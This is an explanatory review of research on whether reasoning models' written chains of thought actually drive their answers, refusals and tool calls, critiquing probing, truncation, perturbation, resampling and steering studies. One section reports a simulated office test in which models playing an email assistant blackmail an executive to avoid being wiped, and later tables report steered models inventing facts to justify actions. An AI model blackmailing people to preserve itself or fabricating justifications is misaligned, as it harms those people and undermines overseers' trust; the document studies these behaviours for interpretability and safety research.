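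The comparison with a reader isn't enough to justify calling the reasoning "performative". The reader was instructed to prefer "N/A" to an early guess, which widens the gap at the start. A person who already knew the answer and explained it from first principles could also write several paragraphs without revealing it. The better evidence that the MMLU reasoning had little effect on the answer is that R1 mostly gave the same answer when forced to answer near the start.

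Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU comparison on four smaller models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained on R1's reasoning traces. The probe could predict the answer earlier in larger models. Averaged over the trace, the probe's accuracy was 55% for the smallest model, 73% for the 32-billion one and 88% for R1. For the smallest model, it started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. This fits what Lanham and colleagues found by cutting traces short, and the likely reason is the same. The result is less certain for the 14-billion model, where the probes failed at most layers, possibly because their training was unstable.

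A probe that reads the answer early can also be used to stop the model early. Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 once the probe's confidence reached 95% and took the probe's prediction as the answer. This kept 97% of the model's accuracy on MMLU and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80% also kept 97% of the accuracy and saved 50% of the tokens. The paper's abstract reports savings of up to 80% on MMLU and up to 30% on GPQA-Diamond, which is inconsistent with the 50% saving on GPQA-Diamond. The 68% and 50% figures are more useful because each comes with a threshold and an accuracy.

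### Task difficulty or model family

Boppana and colleagues conclude that reasoning is performative mainly when the question is easy. Scalena and colleagues found that the model's family mattered more than the task.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of questions. Scalena and colleagues dropped every trace where the model already answered correctly without reasoning, which on a test like MMLU would remove most of the cases that Boppana and colleagues call performative. Scalena and colleagues also used four benchmarks that are all fairly demanding, which made any effect of difficulty harder to detect.

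The slopes in the table support both sides. R1 and GPT-OSS have similar slopes on the easy MMLU questions, 0.417 and 0.435, but very different ones on the hard GPQA-Diamond questions, 0.012 and 0.227. Scalena and colleagues worked with hard questions, where the choice of model made a large difference. Two models are too few to settle the question, and GPT-OSS's slopes are noisier because it writes fewer reasoning steps.

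Difficulty also depends on the model. One model may answer a question from memory that takes another a page of reasoning, so some of the apparent difference between families could come from which questions are easy for each model. To separate the two, one could sort the questions by whether each model answers them correctly without reasoning, then compare families within each group. I suspect the family effect would shrink but remain, because Gemma and gpt-oss were far apart even without the easy cases.

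Neither average helps much in judging a single trace. Making the model answer the same question without reasoning takes one extra run and is far more informative than knowing that the question is hard or that the model is a Gemma.

### Whether backtracking signals real doubt

The two teams also interpret backtracking differently. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark every paragraph that contained a self-correction, a sudden insight or a reconsideration. In 215 of R1's 522 traces on MMLU, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and stayed there. These traces had 2.0 marked moments per 100 paragraphs, compared with 4.5 in the others. For GPT-OSS the rates were 5.3 and 9.6. They conclude that backtracking reflects genuine uncertainty.

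The rates don't support the abstract's stronger claim that these moments occur "almost exclusively" in traces where the probe's belief shifts a lot. At 2.0 per 100 paragraphs, a confident trace of 50 paragraphs would still contain one on average.

The moments when R1 reconsidered also didn't line up well with changes in the probe's confidence. After that confidence jumped by 20 percentage points, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider within the next ten paragraphs on MMLU, but not on GPQA-Diamond. The results depended on the size of the window and the jump, and Boppana and colleagues found that neither doubt nor text consistently appeared first.

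Scalena and colleagues argue that hedging after the commitment boundary only resembles deliberation, because cutting it off doesn't change the answer. This is compatible with the rates above, since a model may hedge more when it is uncertain and still do much of that hedging after its answer has settled. The two teams also counted different things. One told Gemini to mark only genuine changes of course, while Scalena and colleagues looked at the words that open a sentence, so they would count a routine "But let me check" and Gemini perhaps would not.

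More recent work suggests a way to combine the two views. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied three 32-billion-parameter models on five benchmarks and marked every sentence in which a model reached an answer and could have stopped. In 84–89% of traces the model proposed only one answer, but it proposed it about five to nine times on average. After each proposal except the last, it continued with a word like "Wait" or "But" at least half the time.

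To find out what drives this, Cheng and colleagues added a line after each proposal asking for the model's confidence on a scale from 0 to 9. They built a steering vector from the activations for high and low confidence. Adding the vector at the end of a proposal lowered the probability of a backtracking word coming next by 22–34 percentage points, and subtracting it raised the probability by 36–42 points. A vector built directly from backtracking and stopping had a similar effect on backtracking but barely changed the model's reported confidence.

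A "wait" does seem to depend on something like internal confidence, as Boppana and colleagues thought, and it usually leaves the answer unchanged, as Scalena and colleagues found. These findings are compatible, because low confidence can prompt a check that confirms the first answer. In the remaining 11–16% of traces, the model proposed more than one answer, so the checking was not always redundant.

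Without steering, stopping is less closely linked to confidence. Within a trace, the rank correlation between reported confidence and stopping was only 0.22, and the highest value possible with this data was 0.57. Cheng and colleagues point out that models sometimes give up and answer without being confident, and that a steering vector may be stronger than the model's own signal ever is.

### Predicting a refusal from the first token

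*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* applies probes to the decision to refuse or answer a request, rather than to a multiple-choice answer. It tests four open-weight models on 2,500 harmful prompts, many of them written to trick a model into complying, and on several thousand harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. A final response counts as a refusal if at least three of four classifiers label it as one.

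The probe reads a single activation, always at the first token of the reasoning, just after the model has processed the whole request. The separation between refusals and compliances is high there, falls through the body of the trace and rises again at the end. This pattern may help explain why the single-token probe on R1 failed, since that probe had to work at any position in a long trace.

The score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen refused prompt above a randomly chosen answered one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. If the probe gives two refused prompts scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two answered prompts 0.6 and 0.1, it ranks three of the four possible pairs correctly, so the AUROC is 0.75. Plain accuracy would be misleading because Qwen3-8B answers about 91% of the prompts in the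 two main sets, so a probe that always predicted an answer would be right about 91% of the time.

| Model | AUROC from activation | AUROC from the word itself | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.971 | 0.499 | 86.9% | 6.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 0.949 | 0.500 | 70.6% | 21.2% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.897 | 0.515 | 47.3% | 38.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.939 | 0.601 | 26.5% | 44.9% |

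These AUROCs are for harmful and harmless prompts combined. The abstract's lower range, 0.84 to 0.95, can't be for the combined prompts and probably refers to one or both kinds separately. Combining them makes the task somewhat easier, since the models refuse harmful prompts more often. For GPT-OSS-20B, a probe that detected only whether a prompt was harmful would have an AUROC of about 0.65, given the refusal rates in the table.

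The second column of scores is a control, from a probe that received only the first word of the reasoning, without the activation. It stayed at or near chance for three of the models, which shows that these models don't reveal their decision in the opening word. But the word could hardly reveal anything if a model opens nearly every trace the same way, as Olmo's score of exactly 0.500 suggests.

A classifier trained on the text of the prompt would be a tougher comparison. GPT-OSS-20B refused 58% of the harmless prompts from one benchmark and 3% of those from another, so a probe could predict some of its decisions by recognising the style of a request. It is somewhat reassuring that probes placed along the prompt did poorly until close to the end. This suggests that the signal depends on the whole request, although at earlier positions the model had not yet read all of it.

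### How much thinking changes a refusal

To see how soon the outcome settles, the paper takes eight reasoning traces for each prompt, cuts each one at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length, and samples eight final responses from each prefix. If a share *q* of the eight are refusals, the continuation variance is

4q(1 − q),

averaged over the prefixes. It is 0 when all eight agree and 1 when they split evenly. If seven of the eight refuse, *q* is 0.875 and the variance is 4 × 0.875 × 0.125, or about 0.44. Responses decided by coin toss would average 0.875. The measured values were below 0.2 at the first cut and fell from there. A value of 0.2 is about what one would get if 55% of the prefixes were unanimous and the rest split seven to one.

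The paper takes this to mean that later thinking rarely changes the outcome, but the measure can't show that on its own. The eight responses at each cut are generated without further reasoning, so each is a kind of forced answer. The variance is also calculated separately at each cut, so it doesn't show whether the decision changed between cuts. If all eight responses were refusals at 20% of the trace and all eight were compliant at the end, the variance would be zero at both points, even though the thinking in between had reversed the decision.

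Turning the thinking off is a more direct test. The paper samples 32 responses per prompt with thinking and 32 without, and labels each prompt by the majority. Between 70% and 97% of prompts kept the same label, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful. The paper treats the remainder as small, but in the most affected case the label changed on 30% of prompts, which is a lot if thinking only justifies a decision already made. The count also misses shifts too small to change the majority.

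The paper tests whether thinking improves the models' decisions, and no model got better at both complying with harmless requests and refusing harmful ones. With thinking on, Qwen, Olmo and Phi tended to comply more with both kinds of request, while GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both. Forcing the models to think beyond their natural stopping point changed little.

Switches in the reasoning text between favouring refusal and favouring compliance often have no visible effect on the decision. Three language models labelled each sentence in a sample of traces as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of traces contained at least one switch. For each switch, the paper sampled 100 responses from the prefix just before it and 100 from the prefix after it. The refusal rate did not change significantly in 71–92% of switches, and roughly three-quarters of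 switches came when at least 95% of responses already agreed on whether to refuse.

Some of these switches were unlikely to show a detectable effect. When 97 of 100 responses are already refusals, a passage arguing for refusal can add three at most. With 100 samples on each side, a shift of five or ten points can also go undetected. The labels are somewhat uncertain too, because all three labelling models agreed on only 64% of the passages.

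The same data contain evidence that reasoning can help. GPT-OSS-20B complied with fewer harmful prompts when it thought first, which is an improvement for someone who cares mostly about harmful compliance, even though the model also made more needless refusals. When a switch had a significant effect, it moved the outcome in the direction of the text's argument in 87–98% of cases. Such switches were uncommon, occurring 9 to 19 times per 100 traces, depending on the model.

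### A readable decision can still change

A probe can predict the decision with an AUROC of 0.95 at the first token even if the model has not yet decided. Suppose a model refuses half of its prompts in 19 out of 20 runs and the other half in 1 out of 20. A probe that only distinguishes the two kinds of prompt would score exactly 0.95, even though it uses no information specific to a particular run. The written reasoning might still fully determine the decision, if one kind of prompt reliably leads the model to write an argument for refusing and the other kind an argument for complying.

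The first-token probe has a similar limitation. If two runs start from the same prompt and open with the same word, their activations at that word are identical, so the probe must give them the same score. If one run then ends in a refusal and the other doesn't, the difference arose after that word, so the probe measures the model's tendency to refuse on that prompt rather than the outcome of a particular run.

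On easy prompts, the model either almost always refuses or almost never does, so it is unsurprising that a probe can predict the decision early. If someone plainly asks for help poisoning a neighbour, a refusal that is readable at the first token shows only that the model understood the request. A better test would use prompts that the model refuses in only some runs, such as 12 of 32, and apply the probe further into the trace to see when it can tell the runs apart.

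A confident probe reading can still be wrong. In one of R1's MMLU traces, the question was what a line of Python 3 code would print. The probe's top prediction was the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence reached 90% as the model worked through the options. At the 38th step, the reasoning text brought in the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer. Stopping the reasoning at 90% confidence would have produced the wrong answer.

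The refusal experiments contain a larger example. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* tests a defence that adds the sentence "Let's think about safety first" at the start of the model's reasoning. With it, Olmo's compliance with harmful prompts fell from 70.6% to 30.7%, and its refusals of harmless ones rose from 21.2% to 49.1%. The probe had predicted Olmo's decisions at the first token with an AUROC of 0.949, yet the added sentence changed a large share of them. The effect was much weaker on GPT-OSS-20B, where compliance with harmful prompts fell only from 26.5% to 22.5%.

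A probe therefore can't support a claim about causes without an intervention. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) use both in a study of nine models, *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*. They estimate when a model settles on its answer, and check that estimate against other ways of decoding activations and against an ablation, which removes a direction from the activations to test whether the model relies on it.

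## Testing single steps by altering or resampling them

Researchers can isolate the effect of a single step, which cutting a trace short can't do, by altering the step or resampling it. To alter it, they change what the step says, leave the text before it alone and check whether the forced answer changes. To resample it, they remove the step, let the model write something else in its place and have it continue to a new decision. Altering a step shows whether the model uses what the step says at that moment. Resampling shows whether the model would have reached a different decision if it had written something different. The two tests can give different results for the same sentence.

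### Changing the numbers in a step

Zhao, Sun and colleagues introduced the True-Thinking Score in 2025, mainly for mathematical reasoning. To score a step, they keep the steps before it and add the cue "The final result is" right after the step, so that the model has to answer there. They measure the probability of the answer, then add random amounts between −3 and 3 to the numbers in the step and measure it again. If a step has no numbers, they delete it instead.

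On its own, this would miss steps that back up earlier ones. When a step re-derives a result that the trace already contains, altering it changes nothing, because the model can take the result from the earlier text. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeat the test with the numbers in the earlier steps altered as well. If *y* is the model's answer and a prime marks altered text,

necessity = P(*y* | *C*, *s*) − P(*y* | *C*, *s*′)

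sufficiency = P(*y* | *C*′, *s*) − P(*y* | *C*′, *s*′)

score = ½ (|necessity| + |sufficiency|).

In an invented example, a model checks a sum it has already done. With the earlier steps intact, it gives its answer a probability of 0.98 after the correct check and 0.97 after an altered one. With the earlier steps damaged, the probabilities are 0.40 and 0.15. Necessity is the first difference, 0.01, sufficiency is the second, 0.25, and the score is their average, 0.13. Testing the check only with the earlier steps intact would have made it look like padding.

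Because the formula uses absolute values, a step that pushes the model towards a wrong answer counts as much as one that helps, which is right for a test of causation. But the average doesn't show which half of the score is large, and the two halves mean different things, so anyone using the score should report both.

### How many steps score near zero

On AIME competition problems, Zhao and colleagues found that the reasoning steps of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's traces scored about 0.03 on average. Only 6.4% scored above 0.3, and 2.3% above 0.7. High and low scores alternated within a trace, so the traces did not divide neatly into a part that computed the answer and a part that contributed little to it.

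A 2026 revision of the work covers eleven models, from 1.5 billion to about a trillion parameters, and labels a step "decorative" if it scores 0.005 or less. On MATH problems, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, the trillion-parameter model, were decorative, as were nearly 60% of those written by Qwen3.6-35B. Low scores are therefore not limited to small models.

The threshold is a choice, and an experiment in the revision suggests it may be too low. The team built a steering vector, described below, from the difference between high-scoring and zero-scoring steps. When they replaced the high-scoring steps with ones that scored below 0.03, the vector had almost no effect, which suggests that the model treats those steps much like the zero-scoring ones. A threshold of 0.03 would be six times the current one and equal to the average score for the AIME traces. Because the share of "decorative"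 steps could be far larger than the headline figures, it makes sense to report it at several thresholds.

### Removing the low-scoring steps together

When several steps make the same point, altering one may not change the answer, so removing all the low-scoring steps at once is a stronger test. The revision reports that deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved accuracy. This is better evidence of padding than scores for individual steps, although the deleted text may have mattered for some questions.

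The team also trained Nemotron3-Nano-30B on its own pruned traces to make it write less. In the abstract, they report a 66% reduction in length with no loss of performance, but in the results table for MATH, the length falls by only one-third, from 732 tokens to 488. Since 488 is 66.7% of 732, they seem to have reported the share of tokens that remained as the share saved.

Even the smaller saving is weak evidence about what caused the original answers, because training produces a new model. That model's success with shorter traces shows that a model can learn to answer without the deleted steps, but the original model may still have been using some of them.

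### Making a model use or ignore a step

Zhao and colleagues built the steering vector from the activations at the last token of each step, comparing steps that scored at least 0.9 with steps that scored zero. They then added or subtracted this vector at every token of a step, one layer at a time.

They began with altered steps that a model was ignoring, where it still answered correctly despite the false numbers. If adding the vector made the answer wrong, the model had started to follow the false step. They also took altered steps that had misled a model and counted how often subtracting the vector brought back the right answer. The flip rates on MATH, each from the layer where the method worked best, were:

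| Model | Starts following an ignored step (vector / random push) | Stops following a misleading step (vector / random push) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 49.8% / 2.0% | 69.2% / 30.2% |
| Llama-3.1 | 14.0% / 5.0% | 54.2% / 47.9% |
| Nemotron | 59.5% / 21.5% | 56.3% / 44.6% |

Zhao and colleagues describe the second effect as far stronger than that of a random push. This is true for Qwen, but in the other two models a random push had most of the same effect. Perhaps a model that has only just accepted a false number will drop it after almost any disturbance. The first effect is more convincing because a random push rarely makes a model start using a sentence, at least in Qwen and Llama.

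In the revision, the team tests cases where they had damaged the earlier steps and the model then ignored a correct self-check. Applying the same vector to the check at the best layer made the model follow it and recover the right answer in about 51% of these cases. The check was worded the same each time, so a reader could not have told from the text whether the model would use it.

### Where altered numbers mislead

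In one example from the revision, Nemotron3-Nano simplifies a trigonometric expression to cot *x* and then checks the result. Altering the numbers in the check changed the model's confidence by less than one part in a hundred billion, whether or not the earlier steps were damaged. But the earlier text ended with "= cot *x*", which contains no numbers to alter. The damaged version presumably still stated the answer, so the model didn't need the check to recover it. The sufficiency half of the score works only if the damage removes the answer.

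Changing numbers is also of little use when the reasoning is in prose. For a set of common-sense questions, the team had GPT-5 write subtly false versions of each step. In one, it replaced bookstores with train stations, so the step claimed that train stations are designed to sell books and periodicals. This extends the test to other subjects, but a model may disregard a sentence it would not have written itself.

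The score can also miss redundant steps, even though its sufficiency half is meant to catch them. Suppose a model has to add the prices of a coat and a hat. It works out the coat's price in step 1 and the hat's price in step 2, then confirms the hat's price in steps 3 and 4. If the earlier text is intact, altering step 3 or step 4 doesn't change the total, because step 2 already gives the hat's price. If the earlier text is damaged, the coat's price is wrong too, so the total is wrong even when step 3 or step 4 gives the correct price for the hat. Steps 3 and 4 therefore both score near zero, although either could have replaced step 2.

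Early steps have a different problem. The model must answer directly after the step being tested, before it has written the text that would use it. In the earlier coat example, suppose the third sentence works out the first reduced price, £40. The model still favours the wrong option at that point, and the right one, D, might have a probability of 0.30. Changing £40 to £42 might lower it to 0.28. The sentence would score close to zero, even though the next one takes 10% off that £40 to reach the answer.

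The choice of intervention affects which kinds of step appear to matter. *Beyond Uniform Credit* (2026) masks whole spans of reasoning in small models and measures how far the probability of the answer drops. Chains of calculation were over-represented elevenfold among the critical spans, while the revision of Zhao's work found that many calculations scored almost nothing. Both findings could be true if, for example, one in ten calculations were critical but only one in a hundred other spans were. Calculations would then be heavily over-represented among the critical spans, even though nine in ten of them had little effect on the answer.

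### Why late steps score higher

Zhao and colleagues found that later steps score higher on average. Cutting traces short suggested the opposite, because the forced answer had often stopped changing by the middle of the trace.

The likely explanation is that late steps tend to repeat the answer. In the coat example, the last sentence might read "So she pays £36, option D". Cutting the trace just before it leaves D at 0.92, so the sentence seems unnecessary. But scoring the sentence also requires a test with the earlier numbers damaged, where the model can read the answer from the intact last sentence. In that test, to use invented figures, D might have a probability of 0.85 with the original sentence and 0.25 with an altered one. With the earlier text intact, altering the sentence might lower D from 0.95 to 0.80, because the model sometimes copies the wrong number. The score is the average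 of the two drops, (0.15 + 0.60) / 2, or about 0.38, even though the model could have left the sentence out.

The same procedure underrates early steps because their effects appear too late to be counted. So the rise in scores over a trace doesn't show that models do more of their thinking at the end. A better way to judge whether a late sentence caused a particular decision is to compare answers with and without it, leaving the earlier text as the model wrote it. A high sufficiency value shows only that the sentence could have led to the answer if the earlier text had failed to.

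### Letting the model continue from a different sentence

Resampling avoids forced answers, because the model writes the rest of its reasoning and reaches a decision in its own way. *Thought Anchors* (2025) applied the method to single sentences, and Macar and colleagues developed it for decisions. When the model continues from a cut just before sentence Sᵢ, some of the new sentences at that position, Tᵢ, merely put the same idea in other words, so they keep the continuations where Tᵢ is less similar to Sᵢ than the median. The importance of the sentence is then

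importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(decision | Tᵢ differs from Sᵢ) ‖ p(decision | Sᵢ) ],

where D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence described earlier.

But an idea removed at one point can reappear a few sentences later, as the missing playback function might in the "Baby Shark" trace. The decision then hardly changes, so the idea looks irrelevant even though the model used it in both sets of continuations.

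Macar and colleagues deal with this by following the idea through the trace:

1. Cut before the sentence and let the model write the rest again.
2. Find the new sentence closest in meaning to the original.
3. If it is similar enough, add one to the count, cut before that sentence and resample again.
4. Stop when nothing similar appears.

The final count of rounds is the sentence's resilience. A passing remark might disappear after one round, while an idea that the prompt keeps suggesting might survive ten. The team then recalculates importance using only continuations where the idea never returns, and calls this measure counterfactual++ importance.

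### The blackmail case

Macar and colleagues applied both measures to a simulated office in which the model plays Alex, an email assistant. Alex learns from the company's messages that Kyle, an executive, is about to wipe it and is having an affair. For each of four reasoning models, they collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations from every sentence. Other language models classified the outcomes and sorted the sentences by function.

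Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", were the least resilient in all four models and disappeared after one to four rounds. Removing them permanently produced a divergence of only 0.001 to 0.003, which would be a shift of two to four percentage points if the decision were an even choice between two options. Sentences that set out a plan, such as emailing Kyle to threaten him with exposure, had more effect. When the team inserted extra self-preservation sentences, the blackmail rate barely changed.

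The basic importance measure, which does not account for removed ideas that return, showed no clear difference between these types of sentence. The difference appeared only when the extra rounds kept the removed idea from returning.

Filtering the continuations also biases the results in favour of planning sentences. To measure the effect of a plan to threaten Kyle, the researcher keeps only continuations in which nothing like that plan appears. A model that is about to blackmail someone will usually write such a plan at some point, so this rule tends to select continuations that were heading for a different outcome anyway. Excluding a sentence like "My primary goal is survival" skews the selection much less. The near-zero result for self-preservation is therefore more reliable than the estimated size of the planning effect.

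That result concerns written sentences about self-preservation, and the motive could still affect the model's decision. The emails repeatedly mention the wipe, and the prompt tells the model to consider its ability to continue pursuing its goals. A model could act on that information without writing that it wants to survive. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and do not claim that it settles whether self-preservation drives these models. One way to test this would be to rerun the scenario without the planned wipe.

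### Steps that matter although no alternative changes the outcome

Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a sentence pushed the model towards its decision or away from it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) also objects that shifts between irrelevant answers can inflate it. Sampling noise inflates it too, because a divergence can't fall below zero. Two samples of 100 from the same distribution over two outcomes will have a divergence of about 0.01 on average, which is more than the effect of the self-preservation sentences.

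Du and colleagues instead use the advantage, a quantity from reinforcement learning. For a step *a* after a prefix *x*,

advantage = P(original answer | *x*, *a*) − P(original answer | *x*).

In one trace on a geometry problem, the model wrote two similarly worded sentences about a possible mistake, but only the later one changed the probability of its eventual answer. It first wrote that it might have made an error in the setup. Later it wrote that it might have put point A in the wrong place, which led it to find a sign error and raised the probability from about 52% to 94%.

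They call a step consequential if it changes this probability by more than 0.1. With 50 continuations per step, about 2% of Qwen3-1.7B's steps were consequential without thinking mode, and even fewer with it on. Traces for hard problems almost always had at least one consequential step, while many for easy problems had none. This fits with Zhao and colleagues' finding that even AIME traces consist mostly of low-scoring steps, since a trace can contain hundreds of steps with little or no effect and one that decides the answer.

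A step can have an advantage of zero even when the model needs it. Du and colleagues give the example of a logical expression that a capable model always evaluates correctly. The model needs the value of each part to get the final result. But if a researcher removes the step that computes one part, the model writes it again, so the outcome never changes.

They seem to overlook this when they conclude that thinking helps because more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". With thinking mode on, the share of responses in which the model was more likely than not to answer correctly from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61%, but each of these probabilities comes from continuations that contain all the remaining reasoning. In the coat example, the model picks C when it must answer at once, but it might reach D in 95 of 100 fresh traces. The advantage of every sentence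 could then be close to zero, even though the model needed the reasoning as a whole. Forcing the model to answer without reasoning would reveal that need, which resampling alone would miss.

### Small effects that add up

A threshold for single steps also misses influence that builds up slowly. If 30 sentences each raise the probability of an answer by one percentage point, together they can change the decision, though none is consequential by the 0.1 rule. Macar and colleagues saw such a gradual rise when they transplanted hinted traces into a prompt without the hint. They call this reasoning "nudged" and see it as a genuine but biased process in which the hint affects many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to look again.

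Du and colleagues seem to contradict this. They gave Qwen3-1.7B stories about personal conflicts and asked it whether the author was in the wrong. Without a cue, 58% of the responses contained at least one consequential step. With a cue that favoured one verdict, only 15% did, and the model gave that verdict 95% of the time.

Du and colleagues left the cue in the prompt, where it could influence every continuation, so replacing a sentence made no difference. Macar and colleagues instead removed the hint and kept the text, which isolates the text's own effect. A biased trace may well be able to change an answer yet be unnecessary while the cue is in the prompt. Testing whether a trace passed on a cue's influence therefore requires removing the cue.

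Macar and colleagues used a design that needs less compute to find small effects in hiring decisions. They gave Qwen3-8B eight résumés for a mid-level IT job and had it decide whether to interview each candidate. For each version of a résumé, they generated 500 traces, resampled only once from each sentence, and averaged the results over groups of similar sentences. Sentences stating that the only question was whether to interview raised the interview rate, by as much as 7.5 percentage points for one résumé. For another, sentences noting that the candidate spoke English and Spanish lowered the rate by 5.9 points.

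The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" came before a rejection 99% of the time, but its causal effect was tiny because the earlier text had already determined the answer. A study that only correlated sentences with outcomes would have ranked it among the most important. The averages describe kinds of sentence across many traces, so they can't show what a given sentence did in one candidate's rejection.

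### Noise, cost and the choice of test

With 50 continuations on each side, the margin of error for an evenly split decision is about 20 percentage points, so a single comparison can't detect the 10-point change that Du and colleagues look for. They get around this by pooling neighbouring steps and searching for points where the probability jumps to a new level.

In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) tested the limits of this kind of pooling by resampling the reasoning of two 8-billion-parameter models on 100 multiple-choice questions. They found that noise fell with the square root of the number of samples, so halving the noise takes four times as many samples. With 1,000 samples at every token, the answer probabilities formed smooth curves with a few sudden jumps, which suggests that most of the bumps in a curve based on 20 samples are noise.

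Their data took 1.77 billion tokens, or about nine million per question for each model, even with short continuations. Smoothing between the jumps reduced this to about an eighth, with a small increase in error. But around the largest jumps, where precision matters most, smoothing did slightly worse than the raw data. Sampling at wider intervals can miss a jump.

A short limit on continuations can make an ordinary step look like a breakthrough. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) cut the traces of two small models at various points and allowed 1,024 more reasoning tokens. Several traces seemed to contain a point after which the model could suddenly solve the problem. When Bulut raised the limit to 4,096 tokens, one model solved the same problems from just the first 16 tokens of its trace. The apparent breakthroughs were the points where the remaining work began to fit within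 the shorter limit. Only one of 178 combinations of model and problem had a prefix that met the study's criteria for a benefit that a fresh start with the same total number of tokens could not match. Long prefixes did save work, though, and beat fresh starts in all nine cases where Bulut could match the token counts exactly.

Reading the trace cannot replace sampling. Du and colleagues trained language models to pick out consequential steps from the text. On questions similar to those in training, only 8–16% of the steps these models ranked highest were consequential in responses with a correct answer. Given sampling noise, the highest achievable figure was about 72%. The models did much better on responses with a wrong answer, perhaps because a sudden wrong answer at the end is easy to spot. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* reports that probes on activations can predict a sentence's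 importance with much less computation. These predictions could help researchers choose which sentences to resample, but researchers would still have to confirm them by changing the text.

Altering numbers takes far less compute than resampling, because it needs four forced answers per step instead of 50 or 100 full continuations on each side of the comparison. It suits calculations in which the reasoning depends on the numbers and the model can already answer at the point where the researcher interrupts it. Resampling is better for refusals, tool calls and other decisions that the model reasons about in prose, provided that the decision varies between runs. If the model makes the same decision in 99 of 100 runs, replacing any one sentence is unlikely to change it, and removing the whole trace is more useful.

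## Steering a decision from inside while the reasoning grows longer

When a model makes the same decision in 99 of 100 runs, resampling can measure little, but a researcher can still try to change the decision by adding a steering vector to the activations. Esakkiraja and colleagues did this to the decision to call a tool. Many decisions changed, and the reasoning usually argued for the new one. Many others stayed the same, and in some of those cases the reasoning was two or three times as long as usual. The extra reasoning may have led the model back to the original action, or it may have made no difference.

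### Pushing a model towards or away from a tool call

The main experiments used Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, an open-weight reasoning model with nine billion parameters. The requests came from the benchmarks When2Call and the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). Each request comes with a list of tools, and the model either calls one or replies in words, for instance to say that no tool fits. The probe and the steering vector introduced earlier both came from activations just before the first reasoning token, where the probe's AUROC was above 0.90.

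Esakkiraja and colleagues then tested the vector on new requests. They tried to suppress the tool call on 100 requests where the model normally makes one, by subtracting the vector while the model wrote. They tried to inject a call on another 100 where the model normally makes none, by adding the vector. They compared each steered run with the unsteered run on the same request.

At a strength of 12, the vector flipped 49% of Qwen3-4B's tool calls on When2Call and 62% of its decisions not to call. An unrelated vector flipped none, so the flips depend on the vector's direction and don't come from general damage to the computation. The table gives the number of flips in each setting and the average reasoning length in tokens, with and without steering.

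| Model, benchmark and push | Flipped, of 100 | Length when the action flipped | Length when it stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call, suppress | 45 | 537 → 741 (×1.38) | 208 → 477 (×2.30) |
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call, inject | 62 | 420 → 735 (×1.75) | 158 → 156 (×0.98) |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL, suppress | 26 | 442 → 791 (×1.79) | 266 → 474 (×1.78) |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL, inject | 53 | 431 → 598 (×1.39) | 307 → 305 (×1.00) |
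| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call, suppress | 11 | 1,062 → 1,606 (×1.51) | 678 → 645 (×0.95) |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call, inject | 21 | 542 → 568 (×1.05) | 261 → 365 (×1.40) |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL, suppress | 58 | 623 → 1,262 (×2.02) | 259 → 565 (×2.18) |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL, inject | 79 | 716 → 959 (×1.34) | 709 → 819 (×1.16) |

The first row lists 45 flips, but the paper reports 49% elsewhere, a small inconsistency that doesn't affect the argument. The last two rows use a strength of 30, so they can't be compared directly with the others. GLM-Z1-9B appears to resist steering more on When2Call than on BFCL, but the steering on BFCL was two and a half times as strong. A decision that survives a strength of 12 might not survive 30, so calling it "resistant" means little unless the strength is given.

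When the action stayed the same, the traces became longer in five of the eight settings and barely changed or became slightly shorter in the other three. Each multiplier is one average divided by another, so a few very long traces could account for much of the growth.

In all eight settings, decisions that flipped also had longer unsteered traces than decisions that held, although the difference in the last setting was only seven tokens. One likely reason is that the model writes more when a request is unclear, and its decisions on unclear requests are easier to flip. Another is that a longer trace gives the vector more tokens to act on.

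### What the steered traces argue

With the injected push, the trace for the "Baby Shark" request still includes the fact that the only available function sets the volume. But the model then concludes that the user must have wanted that function and settles on a volume of 100, although the user never mentioned a volume.

To see how common this was, Esakkiraja and colleagues had two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, compare each steered trace with its unsteered counterpart and pick one of six categories. Adding up the cases where both judges agreed, across both models and both benchmarks, gives these totals:

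| Category | What the steered trace does | Flipped to a call | Flipped to no call | Action unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seamless divergence | Argues fluently for a different action | 1 | 23 | 3 |
| Confabulated support | Invents facts, values or user wishes to justify the action | 108 | 4 | 4 |
| Constraint override | Admits an obstacle, then dismisses it on weak grounds | 48 | 0 | 1 |
| Inflated deliberation | Hedges and re-checks much more | 0 | 29 | 104 |
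| Decision instability | Argues for one action, then turns to the other | 4 | 32 | 2 |
| No meaningful difference | Reads much like the unsteered trace | 0 | 0 | 239 |

When steering produced a tool call, the model invented support or dismissed an obstacle in its trace in 156 of 161 cases. When steering removed a call, the model usually wavered or hedged instead. Some of this difference probably comes from the task, since a tool call needs arguments and the model has to make up any that the request doesn't supply, while it needs only a doubt to decline.

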